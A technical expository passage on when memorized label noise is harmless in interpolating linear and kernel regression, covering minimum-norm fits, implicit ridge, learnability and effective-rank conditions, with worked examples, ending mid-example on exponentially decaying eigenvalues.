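# Overfitting to noise and the eigenvalue spectrum: when memorized label noise is harmless and when it raises test error

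## The setting: linear regression, kernels and gradient descent

Overfitting means fitting the random quirks of a training sample along with the pattern that holds in new data. Training labels usually contain some noise, a random part that cannot be predicted from the inputs, such as a measurement error or a wrong label on a photograph. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit every label exactly, noise included. Statisticians call this interpolation, and textbooks long advised against it. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes one textbook that considers interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

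The warning is based partly on a theorem from statistical learning theory, which assigns each class of models a capacity that measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. With enough data relative to that capacity, the training error of every model in the class is close to its test error. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that this does not strictly imply that a model from such a class will predict badly. That conclusion came from statistical intuition.

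Contrary to intuition, a neural network that can memorize random labels can still generalize well when trained on true ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on it without changing the training settings. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted 100% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set, but it reached 85.75% test accuracy with every explicit safeguard against overfitting switched off. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random training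 labels.

The network fitted random labels, so training can't be limited to a small, simple subset of the functions it could express, and the old theorem can't be applied to such a subset instead. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that if noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on a fraction q of new cases, an interpolating model has zero training error and a test error of at least q. The gap between the two is then at least q however much data there is, so we can't explain why such a model predicts well by showing that the gap is small.

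The harm from fitting label noise varies between experiments. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with that share until it reached the 90% of random guessing. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found almost no harm. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. The models reproduced the wrong answers but still got the first digit of unseen sums, the measure the experiment tracked, right nearly every time. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, report a result in between. Their two-layer networks learned addition modulo 113 from training sets with up to 80% wrong answers. The accuracy of the raw outputs on test data fell sharply, but it became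 near-perfect again when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, so the networks had learned the rule as well as the noise.

Linear regression is the simplest model in which one can work out what determines how much memorized label noise raises test error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that harmless interpolation occurs even in simple linear models.

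### Excess risk, one component at a time

The linear model is

y = x·θ + ε,

where x is a vector of input features with mean zero, θ is an unknown vector of target coefficients, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The product x·θ is the signal. A learner sees n samples, which fill a matrix X with one input per row and a vector y of labels, and returns an estimate θ̂. The number of parameters, p, exceeds n and may be infinite, so many different vectors θ̂ fit the labels exactly.

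The eigenvectors of the input covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the data along eigenvector i, with λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … . Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) note in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* that rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors loses no generality. From here on, x_i and θ_i are the coordinates of x and θ along eigenvector i, and "component i" means that direction.

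Let e_i = θ̂_i − θ_i be the error in the coefficient of component i. On a fresh test point the prediction misses the label by ε − Σ_i x_i e_i. Squaring this and averaging gives σ² from the noise. The cross terms between noise and input vanish, because the noise on a new point has nothing to do with its input. The products x_i x_j with i ≠ j also average to zero, because the components are uncorrelated. What remains is

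expected squared test error = σ² + Σ_i λ_i e_i².

No predictor can have an expected squared test error below σ². The remaining term, Σ_i λ_i e_i², is the excess risk, the amount by which a predictor's expected test error exceeds this minimum. An error of 1 in a coefficient adds 1 to the excess risk if its eigenvalue is 1, and 0.001 if its eigenvalue is 0.001.

Fitted noise can be harmless if the fit spreads it thinly across many components with tiny eigenvalues. New data vary little along these directions, so an error in a coefficient there adds little to test error unless it is large. A single small component doesn't help, because shifting a typical prediction by c through component i alone means changing its coefficient by about c/√λ_i, which adds about λ_i(c/√λ_i)² = c² to the test error, whatever the eigenvalue.

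### Where gradient descent ends

Of all the exact fits, which one does training produce? Gradient descent on the squared error starts at θ̂ = 0 and repeatedly replaces θ̂ with θ̂ + ηXᵀ(y − Xθ̂), where η is a small step size. If the n training inputs are linearly independent, three steps settle where it ends:

1. Every update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so θ̂ always has the form Xᵀa for some vector a.
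2. The training error goes to zero, so the limit satisfies XXᵀa = y, which has exactly one solution: θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
3. Any other exact fit is θ̂ + v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to θ̂ and ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger.

The limit is the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest parameter norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove the convergence in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) contains the perpendicularity argument of the third step. Ridge regression, θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y, converges to the same vector as the penalty δ on the squared norm shrinks to zero.

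The result depends on the algorithm, its starting point and running it to the end. Stopping sooner gives a different coefficient vector, and gradient descent started away from zero ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point. Other optimizers can select other fits. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) cites work in which Adam and SignSGD, which rescale each parameter's update, select in various regimes the fit whose largest coefficient in absolute value is as small as possible. Most of the theory concerns the fit with the minimum Euclidean norm, partly because it has a closed formula and the others usually do not.

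### Bias and variance

Putting y = Xθ + ε into the formula for θ̂ splits the estimate into two parts:

θ̂ = Pθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, with P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix P projects onto the span of the training inputs, an n-dimensional slice of a p-dimensional space. The fit keeps the part of θ inside the slice and sets the part outside it to zero. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is then the sum of two terms:

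- bias = Σ_i λ_i [((I − P)θ)_i]², the signal that the fit does not recover;
- variance = σ² · trace(Σ(XᵀX)⁺), the noise that it has fitted, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.

The bias would be there even if the labels had no noise at all. The variance does not depend on θ.

Hastie and colleagues work out the case where all eigenvalues equal 1. As n and p grow in a fixed ratio with p > n, the bias tends to ‖θ‖²(1 − n/p) and the variance to σ²n/(p − n). With 10% more parameters than samples, the variance is ten times σ², so the fit is terrible. With ten times as many parameters as samples, the variance drops to σ²/9 because the fit spreads the noise over many directions. The noise then does little damage, but the model has learned very little, since the bias has risen to 90% of ‖θ‖², the excess risk of always predicting zero.

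The same formulas produce the double descent curve. With fewer parameters than samples (p < n), the bias is zero and the variance is σ²p/(n − p). The variance diverges as p approaches n from below and falls again as p increases beyond n.

Equal eigenvalues cannot make both terms small. That requires a few large components that carry the signal and can be estimated from n samples, plus many small ones that absorb the noise. Hastie and colleagues find that when θ aligns with the top eigenvectors, the risk can keep falling indefinitely as parameters are added. The number of small components needed depends on how unequal their eigenvalues are, which effective rank measures.

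### Kernels and wide networks

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights that solve a linear system. The predictions can be highly nonlinear in x, yet the method is linear regression in other coordinates. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, set out the correspondence. A kernel has eigenfunctions φ_i and eigenvalues λ_i, which satisfy

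E_x′[K(x, x′) φ_i(x′)] = λ_i φ_i(x),

and the φ_i are uncorrelated with average square 1. Now take √λ_i φ_i(x) as the features. The dot product of two feature vectors is K(x, x′), and the second moment of feature i is λ_i. Kernel regression with no ridge is the minimum-norm interpolator on these features, and everything above carries over, with the kernel's eigenvalues in place of the covariance's.

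Tsigler and Bartlett considered learning cos(3z) from 60 points, and *Generalisation and benign over-fitting for linear regression onto random functional covariates* (2025) extends their example with features √(2λ_k) cos(kz) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If z is uniform on a circle, feature k has variance λ_k. The target's only nonzero coefficient is 1/√(2λ_3), at k = 3. The eigenvalues determine how large a coefficient the fit needs for each wave to reach a given amplitude. Fast waves with small but nonzero eigenvalues let the fit pass through noisy points with narrow wiggles, while the slow wave cos(3z) predicts the target.

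Zhang and colleagues had already found that such fits can predict well. Solving the kernel system exactly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave a test error of 1.2%, and adding a ridge did not improve it. They also found that a small norm does not by itself explain this accuracy, since preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues generalize this objection, arguing that calling the selected fit "simple" does not explain its accuracy because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction. In the linear model, we can explain the excess risk without appealing to simplicity, because λ_i, θ_i, σ² and n determine it directly, at least for Gaussian inputs.

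The link to neural networks runs through a Taylor expansion. Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w, and w₀ for its random starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. This is nonlinear in x but linear in w − w₀, so training is linear regression with the gradient as feature vector, and it starts from zero because w − w₀ does. The dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. They proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide the kernel tends to a fixed limit and stays there throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared real networks of practical size with their linear approximations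 and found close agreement in the predictions.

Hastie and colleagues limit this approximation to "lazy training", where the weights barely move. Ordinary networks also learn their features, which changes the kernel and its eigenvalues. Replacing the gradient features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance is a further hypothesis, which mathematicians have confirmed in particular examples but do not expect to hold for every data distribution.

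### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues sort learning methods by how their test error on noisy data changes as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk of the fitted model tends to the best possible value, which is σ² here. It is tempered if the risk tends to a larger finite value, as when joining neighbouring data points with straight lines. It is catastrophic if the risk tends to infinity, as with a polynomial of just high enough degree to pass through every point.

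The meaning of these terms depends on what stays fixed as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues fix the data distribution, which matches collecting more examples of the same task. Many proofs of benign overfitting instead let the input dimension grow with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting can then occur for a much wider range of eigenvalue patterns than with a single fixed, infinite-dimensional distribution.

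## Where the fitted noise goes when a model interpolates

The coefficients of an interpolating model contain all the noise in its n training labels. How much that noise affects predictions on new inputs depends mostly on how many components it is spread across. Tsigler and Bartlett begin with two cases that need only a few lines of algebra: data with far fewer components than samples, and data with far more.

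### Few components, many samples

Suppose the data vary along only k components, with k much smaller than n. No choice of k coefficients can fit n noisy labels exactly, so ordinary least squares takes the θ̂ with the smallest training error. As θ̂ runs over all its possible values, the vector of predictions Xθ̂ runs over a k-dimensional slice of the n-dimensional space that contains y. Least squares picks the point of the slice nearest to y. The signal Xθ already lies in the slice, so the predictions on the training inputs miss the signal by exactly the part of the noise that lies there too:

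X(θ̂ − θ) = Πε,

where Π projects onto the slice. The noise has variance σ² along each of n perpendicular directions and the slice spans k of them, so the squared length of Πε is σ²k on average. That squared length also equals (θ̂ − θ)ᵀXᵀX(θ̂ − θ). With n far above k, the matrix XᵀX is close to nΣ, which makes the squared length about n times the excess risk. Dividing by n gives

excess risk ≈ σ²k/n.

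As long as the samples determine every coefficient, fitted noise adds the same amount to the excess risk in every component, however small its eigenvalue. Data that barely vary along a direction carry little information about its coefficient, and the typical squared error in coefficient i is σ²/(nλ_i). The excess risk weights that error by λ_i, so each component adds σ²/n. With 100 samples, components with eigenvalues 0.001 and 1 each add σ²/100, even though the coefficient of the first is off by about 32 times as much.

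### Many equal components, few samples

Now let p be much larger than n, with independent Gaussian coordinates and every eigenvalue equal to 1. Each training input then has a squared length close to p, while the dot product of two different inputs is only of order √p. So XXᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix, and the minimum-norm interpolator is approximately

θ̂ ≈ Xᵀy/p.

The model's prediction at an input x is Σ_j (x·x_j)y_j/p, where the sum runs over the n training inputs and p is the number of features. At a training input, the dot product of the input with itself is about p, so that term returns the memorized label. At a new input, all n dot products are of order √p with random signs, so their weighted sum is about √(np)/p = √(n/p) times the size of a typical label. Label noise with variance σ² therefore adds a variance of about σ²n/p to the prediction. With n = 100 and p = 10,000,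 the model reproduces all the noise at the training inputs, but only about 1% of the noise variance appears in its predictions at new inputs.

The signal shrinks in the same way. By the bias formula for equal eigenvalues, ‖θ‖²(1 − n/p), the model in the example loses 99% of the signal. Tsigler and Bartlett observe that such a model effectively predicts zero away from its training data, which is a good prediction only if there is no signal.

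### Five fits to a cosine

Both cases appear in Tsigler and Bartlett's example of learning cos(3z) from 60 points. The points z are uniform between 0 and π and the label noise has standard deviation 0.4, so σ² = 0.16, against an average squared signal of 0.5. Tsigler and Bartlett fit cosine features cos(mz) for m = 1 up to some limit:

- With 2 features the model cannot represent cos(3z), and it underfits.
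- With 3 features it can, and this is the best of the five fits. The rule σ²k/n puts its excess risk at 0.008.
- With 50 features, almost as many as there are points, the curve swings widely to follow the noise.
- With 2,000 features the curve passes through every point and is close to zero everywhere else.
- With 2,000 features of the form cos(mz)/m it also passes through every point, but between the points it follows cos(3z).

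The last two fits differ only in their feature weights. Dividing feature m by m divides its eigenvalue by m², and the feature then needs a coefficient of ma to produce a wave of amplitude a. Fast waves therefore add more to the norm, so the minimum-norm fit uses them only for what the slow waves leave over, which is mostly noise.

The weighted fit's squared norm, the sum of m²a² over all the waves, is proportional to the average squared slope of the fitted curve. The curve through the 60 points with the smallest average squared slope joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and the weighted fit comes close to it. The prediction at a new point a fraction t of the way between two training points therefore includes their noise with weights 1 − t and t. Averaged over t, the squared weights sum to 2/3, so the excess risk is about 2σ²/3, or 0.11. Tsigler and Bartlett label this fit "benign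 overfitting". It is far better than the unweighted fit, which loses nearly the whole signal, but the 2/3 does not shrink as n grows, so the fit is tempered in Mallinar and colleagues' sense.

The three-feature model performs best partly because the most useful features come first. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) compare adding features in order of usefulness with adding them at random. In their example with 40 samples and 100 features, the best model with ordered features uses fewer features than samples, while the best model with randomly added features uses all 100. Large interpolating models are most useful when we don't know in advance which features matter.

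### A formula for any set of eigenvalues

Most data fall between the two extreme cases. For these, a formula gives the expected test error from the eigenvalues, the target coefficients, the noise variance and n. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, trace it to work by Sollich in 2001. Several groups have since rederived it using statistical physics and random matrix theory. The formula has three steps.

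1. Find the implicit ridge κ, the positive number that solves Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n.
2. Compute the learnability of each component, L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ).
3. Then

test error ≈ [n/(n − Σ_i L_i²)] · [Σ_i (1 − L_i)² λ_iθ_i² + σ²].

Subtracting σ² gives the excess risk. With no ridge and fewer components than samples, the sum in step 1 cannot reach n, so κ is zero.

Learnability is the fraction of a coefficient that the fit recovers on average. A component with an eigenvalue far above κ has a learnability near 1, and one with an eigenvalue far below κ has a learnability near 0. Simon and colleagues derive this by comparing the fit with and without component i. Take δ = 0. The fit recovers the part Pθ of the target, so the recovered fraction of coefficient i is the diagonal entry P_ii. Write column i of X as √λ_i z_i, where z_i lists the n values of the component scaled to variance 1, and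 let A be XXᵀ without the contribution of component i. A standard identity for the inverse of A + λ_i z_i z_iᵀ gives

P_ii = λ_i s_i/(1 + λ_i s_i), with s_i = z_iᵀA⁻¹z_i.

This has the form λ_i/(λ_i + κ) with κ = 1/s_i. If the components are independent, z_i is independent of A, and s_i is close to the trace of A⁻¹. Removing one component out of many hardly changes that trace, so κ is nearly the same for every component.

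The value of κ follows from a rule that holds exactly. P projects onto an n-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries always add up to n. Without a ridge, the learnabilities therefore add up to n. A ridge reduces this total by δ/κ. Simon and colleagues call the rule a conservation law, and they checked it on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to the number of training points, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks. Because the total is fixed, raising one eigenvalue can increase the learnability of its own component but only reduce that of the others.

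The factor n/(n − ΣL_i²) comes from the random error in the coefficients. According to Simon and colleagues, the random error in component i adds L_i²/n times the whole test error to the test error. The multiplier is the whole test error and not just σ² because any signal that the fit misses disturbs the other coefficients much as noise does. Adding everything up,

test error = σ² + Σ_i (1 − L_i)² λ_iθ_i² + (test error) · Σ_i L_i²/n,

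and solving for the test error gives step 3. The part due to label noise alone is the variance term,

variance = σ² · ΣL_i²/(n − ΣL_i²).

Without a ridge, the learnabilities must sum to n, but the harm from noise depends on the sum of their squares, ΣL_i². A hundred components with learnability 0.01 contribute as much to the first sum as one component with learnability 1, but only a hundredth as much to the second. Noise therefore does little harm when the total is spread over many components with small learnability. When n components have learnability 1 and the rest have 0, ΣL_i² equals n and the test error diverges. Simon and colleagues identify this as the cause of the double descent peak.

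Both extreme cases follow from the formula. Every learnability is 1 when there are fewer components than samples (k < n), and n/p when there are p > n components with equal eigenvalues. In both cases the variance reduces to the expressions of Hastie and colleagues, which are close to σ²k/n when k is far below n and σ²n/p when p is far above n.

### The Gaussian assumption

The derivation treats the components as independent Gaussian variables. The eigenfunctions of a kernel are uncorrelated, but they are rarely independent because they are all functions of the same input. For example, cos(z) determines cos(2z) = 2cos²(z) − 1. Without independence, the step showing that s_i is close to a trace can fail.

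When the components are independent and the i-th eigenvalue falls as a power of i, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ stays at about nλ_n or above. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with cosine and sine features in which it fell well below nλ_n. A fit may then need very large coefficients to reproduce some patterns of noise. With a neural tangent kernel on points in a disk, test error grew with n, although the Gaussian formula would predict a bounded error from the decay of that kernel's eigenvalues.

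But a tiny eigenvalue of XXᵀ does not always ruin the predictions. For the Laplace kernel on a line, Cheng and colleagues found the same collapse, but the test error stayed bounded. The straight-line picture suggests that this is because two training points that almost coincide but have different noise force a very steep segment between them, and few new points land there. In the cosine example, a mild case, the formula overestimates the excess risk. For the 2,000 weighted features it gives κ ≈ 0.00033 and an excess risk of about 1.0σ², while joining the points with straight lines gives about 0.67σ².

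Dependent features can also give a variance close to the Gaussian result. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, fit noisy labels at n grid points, chosen at random from D, using p frequencies, also chosen at random from D. As n, p and D grow in proportion, the variance term, averaged over the whole grid, tends to σ²(1 − p/D)·p/(n − p) for p < n and to σ²(1 − n/D)·n/(p − n) for p > n. Each limit is the Gaussian expression multiplied by a factor below 1. The error diverges at p = n in both models.

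*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proves a bound on the formula's relative error without assuming Gaussian components. The proof instead requires that the large components not have too heavy tails, and that the many small ones together contribute nearly a multiple of the identity matrix to XXᵀ, as the p equal components did above. These conditions hold for kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs, when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. The relative error is then at most of order d^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

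The formula is more accurate on real data than the proofs guarantee. Misiakiewicz and Saeed fitted between 2 and 20,000 MNIST digits exactly, using three kernels and no ridge. The formula, with eigenvalues and target coefficients estimated from 25,000 images, matched the measured test errors. It is less useful for forecasting because one normally has to estimate those quantities from a large labelled sample. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, reduced the need for such a sample. For kernels that do not change when the inputs are rotated, they approximate the eigenfunctions by polynomials in the principal directions of the data. Each eigenvalue is then a product of the variances along those directions, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. This let them predict test error against sample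 size on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without computing the kernel's eigenvalues numerically.

### Three tails

The formula makes it possible to vary the tail of small components while leaving everything else alone. Take n = 100 samples, no ridge, and a head of 10 components with eigenvalue 1. Then add one of three tails:

| Tail | κ | L_i in the head | L_i in the tail | ΣL_i² | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
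| 10,000 components of 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 9.0 | 0.10σ² |
| 200 components of 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 49.9 | 1.0σ² |
| 80 components of 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 9σ² |

With 10,000 tail components, κ solves 10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ) = 100. The learnabilities sum to 9 in the head and 91 in the tail, where each component has 0.009. The squared learnabilities sum to 8.1 in the head and 0.8 in the tail, so nearly all the variance comes from estimating the 10 head coefficients. Estimating them would add a variance of about σ²k/n = 0.10σ² even in a model that did not interpolate.

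The tail acts on the head like a ridge penalty. Its contribution to XXᵀ is close to 10 times the identity matrix, because its eigenvalues add up to 10 and thousands of components average out the randomness. A ridge of δ = 10 adds exactly 10 times the identity. Replacing the tail with that ridge gives κ ≈ 0.110, almost the same shrinkage, and a variance of 0.088σ². Unlike the ridge model, the interpolating model fits every label exactly, which raises its variance by about 0.01σ², or σ²n/p for the 10,000 tail components.

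Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, bound this shrinkage by proving that, without an explicit ridge, κ is always below the sum of the tail eigenvalues divided by n − k, where k is the size of the head. Here the bound is 10/90, or 0.111. Shrinkage of this size removes about 1% of the signal variance in the head, but the model would lose almost all of any signal in the tail.

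The tail of 200 components has the same total variance, 10, but spreads the noise over far fewer components. Each has a learnability of 0.45, the squared learnabilities sum to 41, and the variance term is ten times as large. The model's test error is about twice the minimum, σ², even if it recovers the signal perfectly. A tail of 1,000 components with eigenvalue 0.01, which also has a total variance of 10, falls between the two: κ is 0.1 and the variance term is 0.20σ².

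With 80 tail components, the eigenvalue is 0.001, the same as in the harmless case, but the result is by far the worst. The model has 90 coefficients for 100 labels, slightly too few to interpolate, and the samples determine every coefficient, so nothing shrinks those on the tail components. The formula gives a variance of (90/10)σ² = 9σ². For Gaussian data, Belkin and colleagues have an exact expression, σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2, which gives (90/9)σ² = 10σ². They state it for equal eigenvalues, but it also applies here because rescaling a feature does not change the least-squares predictions when there are fewer components than samples.

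For the 10 head components alone, the same expression gives 0.11σ². The 80 extra components have a combined variance of only 0.08, against 10 for the head, yet they make the test error from noise about 90 times as large. With ten more, the model would have 100 components and interpolate exactly, and its expected test error would be infinite.

For memorized noise to be harmless, the tail of the spectrum must have small eigenvalues and many more components than there are samples, so that no single component absorbs much of the noise. If the tail eigenvalues are unequal, a few components with larger eigenvalues can absorb most of the noise, so the finite-sample theorem of Bartlett and colleagues uses effective rank instead of the number of components.

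## Effective rank: the condition for harmless interpolation

Unequal tail eigenvalues can raise the variance term even when the number of tail components and their total variance stay the same. The harmless tail in the last example has 10,000 components with a total variance of 10. If 50 of them receive half of that variance, those 50 each have eigenvalue 0.1, and the other 9,950 each have about 0.0005. With 100 samples and the same head of 10 components with eigenvalue 1, the variance term rises from 0.10σ² to 0.33σ².

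Bartlett and colleagues use two effective ranks for the components after the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

The rank r_k is the tail's total variance divided by its largest eigenvalue. R_k is less sensitive to a single large eigenvalue because it depends on the squares of all the tail eigenvalues. When the tail eigenvalues are equal, both ranks equal the number of tail components, and in general 1 ≤ r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². In the example, both ranks of the even tail are 10,000, while the uneven tail has r_10 = 100 and R_10 = 199.

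### The theorem

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues concerns the minimum-norm interpolator. Its main assumptions are that the labels are a linear signal plus sub-Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the components are independent and sub-Gaussian. Sub-Gaussian means that extreme values are about as rare as for a Gaussian variable, or rarer. The data must also vary along more than n components, so that an exact fit exists.

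The boundary between head and tail is at

k* = the smallest k with r_k ≥ bn,

where b is a constant above 1. Two more constants, c and c₁, appear in the result. All three depend only on how heavy the tails of the features' distribution are, and not on n, the eigenvalues or the target.

- If k* is at least n/c₁, or if no k satisfies the condition, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c.
- Otherwise the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).
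- In the second case, with probability at least 1 − u, the excess risk is also at most c·log(1/u)·σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) plus a bound on the bias, c‖θ‖²λ_1·max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/u)/n)}. This holds for any u with log(1/u) < n/c.

The upper bound is for Gaussian noise; for other sub-Gaussian noise, a measure of the noise's spread replaces σ². The upper and lower bounds contain the same expression, k*/n + n/R_{k*}, so this expression gives the variance up to a constant factor.

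The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n samples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from noise in the tail, and it reduces to n/(p − k*) when the tail eigenvalues are equal. The rule for k* is equivalent to λ_{k+1} ≤ (Σ_{i>k}λ_i/n)/b. When the tail is long, Σ_{i>k}λ_i/n is close to the implicit ridge κ, so the head consists of roughly the components whose eigenvalues exceed κ.

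The proof does not give a practical value of b. The table below applies the rule with b = 1.5 to 100 samples and a head of 10 components with eigenvalue 1. The last column is the variance term from the more exact formula in the previous section.

| Tail | r_10 | R_10 | k* | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Variance term / σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 components of 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
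| 1,000 components of 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 of 0.1 and 9,950 of 0.0005 | 100 | 199 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 200 components of 0.05 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 80 components of 0.001 | 80 | 80 | none | – | 9 |

The theorem's expression is within a factor of two of the formula wherever k* exists. In the uneven tail, the rule moves the 50 larger components into the head and counts them as fully estimated, which overstates their contribution because their learnability is only 0.56. Leaving them in the tail, with the boundary at 10, would give almost the same figure, 0.60.

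The tail of 200 components is a borderline case. With b = 3, no k would qualify, and the theorem would give only a lower bound of order σ². The theorem does not cover the tail of 80, because the model cannot interpolate. With eleven more tail components, the model could interpolate, but r_10 would be only 91, so the lower bound of σ²/c would apply.

### Why a long tail acts like a ridge

Let z_i be the list of the n values of component i, scaled to variance 1. The tail contributes the matrix

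A_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i z_i z_iᵀ

to XXᵀ. Write T_k for the tail's total variance, Σ_{i>k}λ_i. If v is any direction in the n-dimensional space of labels, then

vᵀA_k v = Σ_{i>k} λ_i (v·z_i)².

Every (v·z_i)² has mean 1, so the sum has mean T_k for every direction v. The sum has many independent terms, so it usually stays close to T_k. For a single direction, it differs from T_k by more than a constant times max(tλ_{k+1}, √(tΣ_{i>k}λ_i²)) with probability at most 2e^(−t).

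To show that A_k is close to a multiple of the identity, Bartlett and colleagues need to control its value in every direction at once. They check a grid of at most 9^n directions, which is fine enough to control all the others. The failure probabilities add up over the grid, so t must be somewhat larger than n·ln 9, or about 2.2n. The deviation is then of order nλ_{k+1} + √(nΣ_{i>k}λ_i²). Dividing by T_k turns the two terms into n/r_k and √(n/R_k), and both are small when r_k is much larger than n. In that case A_k is close to T_k times the identity. When r_k is only a constant multiple of n, the eigenvalues of A_k are still within a constant factor of T_k.

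If r_k is well below n, component k + 1 alone is enough to keep the eigenvalues of A_k from being nearly equal. It adds λ_{k+1}z_{k+1}z_{k+1}ᵀ to the matrix, and the nonzero eigenvalue of this term is about nλ_{k+1}, which is larger than T_k, the average eigenvalue of A_k.

The effect on the head follows from a short calculation. Fix the head coefficients at some vector v and let g be the list of gaps between the labels and the head's predictions. The tail has to fill these gaps exactly, and the smallest squared norm with which it can do so is gᵀA_k⁻¹g. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore has the head coefficients that minimize

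‖v‖² + gᵀA_k⁻¹g ≈ ‖v‖² + ‖g‖²/T_k.

Multiplying by T_k gives the objective of ridge regression on the head alone, with ridge δ = T_k. So the tail affects the fit of the head only by adding shrinkage.

The variance is the sum over components of σ²λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i. For a tail component, z_i has squared length about n and (XXᵀ)⁻² is at most of order 1/T_k², so the tail contributes at most about σ²nΣ_{i>k}λ_i²/T_k² = σ²n/R_k. For a head component, λ_i also appears inside XXᵀ. When λ_i is large, it cancels and leaves about σ²/n whatever the eigenvalue, so the k head components contribute about σ²k/n.

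For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues show that component i contributes at least a constant times σ²L_i²/n, where L_i is the learnability computed with κ = T_k/n + λ_{k+1}. The theorem contains the same sum of squared learnabilities as the more exact formula, with constants in place of exact factors.

### Which eigenvalues satisfy the condition

The excess risk vanishes as n grows only if the variance vanishes and the fit recovers the signal. Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. The first condition limits the total variance of the data relative to the largest eigenvalue, and the other two require the eigenvalues to have a heavy tail.

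In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed eigenvalues, these requirements leave very little room. Suppose λ_i = i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1). The spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, for the following reasons:

- If α > 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k. Reaching bn then takes a number of components proportional to n, so k*/n does not vanish. This case includes the power laws of many kernels.
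- If α < 1, or if α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, so r_0 is infinite.
- If α = 1 and β > 1, the sum is finite and r_k grows like k·ln k, slightly faster than k. Then k* is of order n/ln n.

Even in the benign case, both parts of the variance shrink like 1/ln n, so going from a thousand samples to a million only halves them.

Many more spectra become benign when the eigenvalues may change with n. The power law λ_i = i^(−α_n) is benign when α_n falls to 1 slowly enough that n(α_n − 1) still tends to infinity. A power law with α below 1 is benign if it stops after p components, where p grows faster than n but slower than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2, p can grow at any rate strictly between n and n².

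The example that Bartlett and colleagues consider most typical has eigenvalues that fall exponentially, plus a small constant:

λ_i = e^(−i/τ) + ε for i ≤ p, and 0 beyond.

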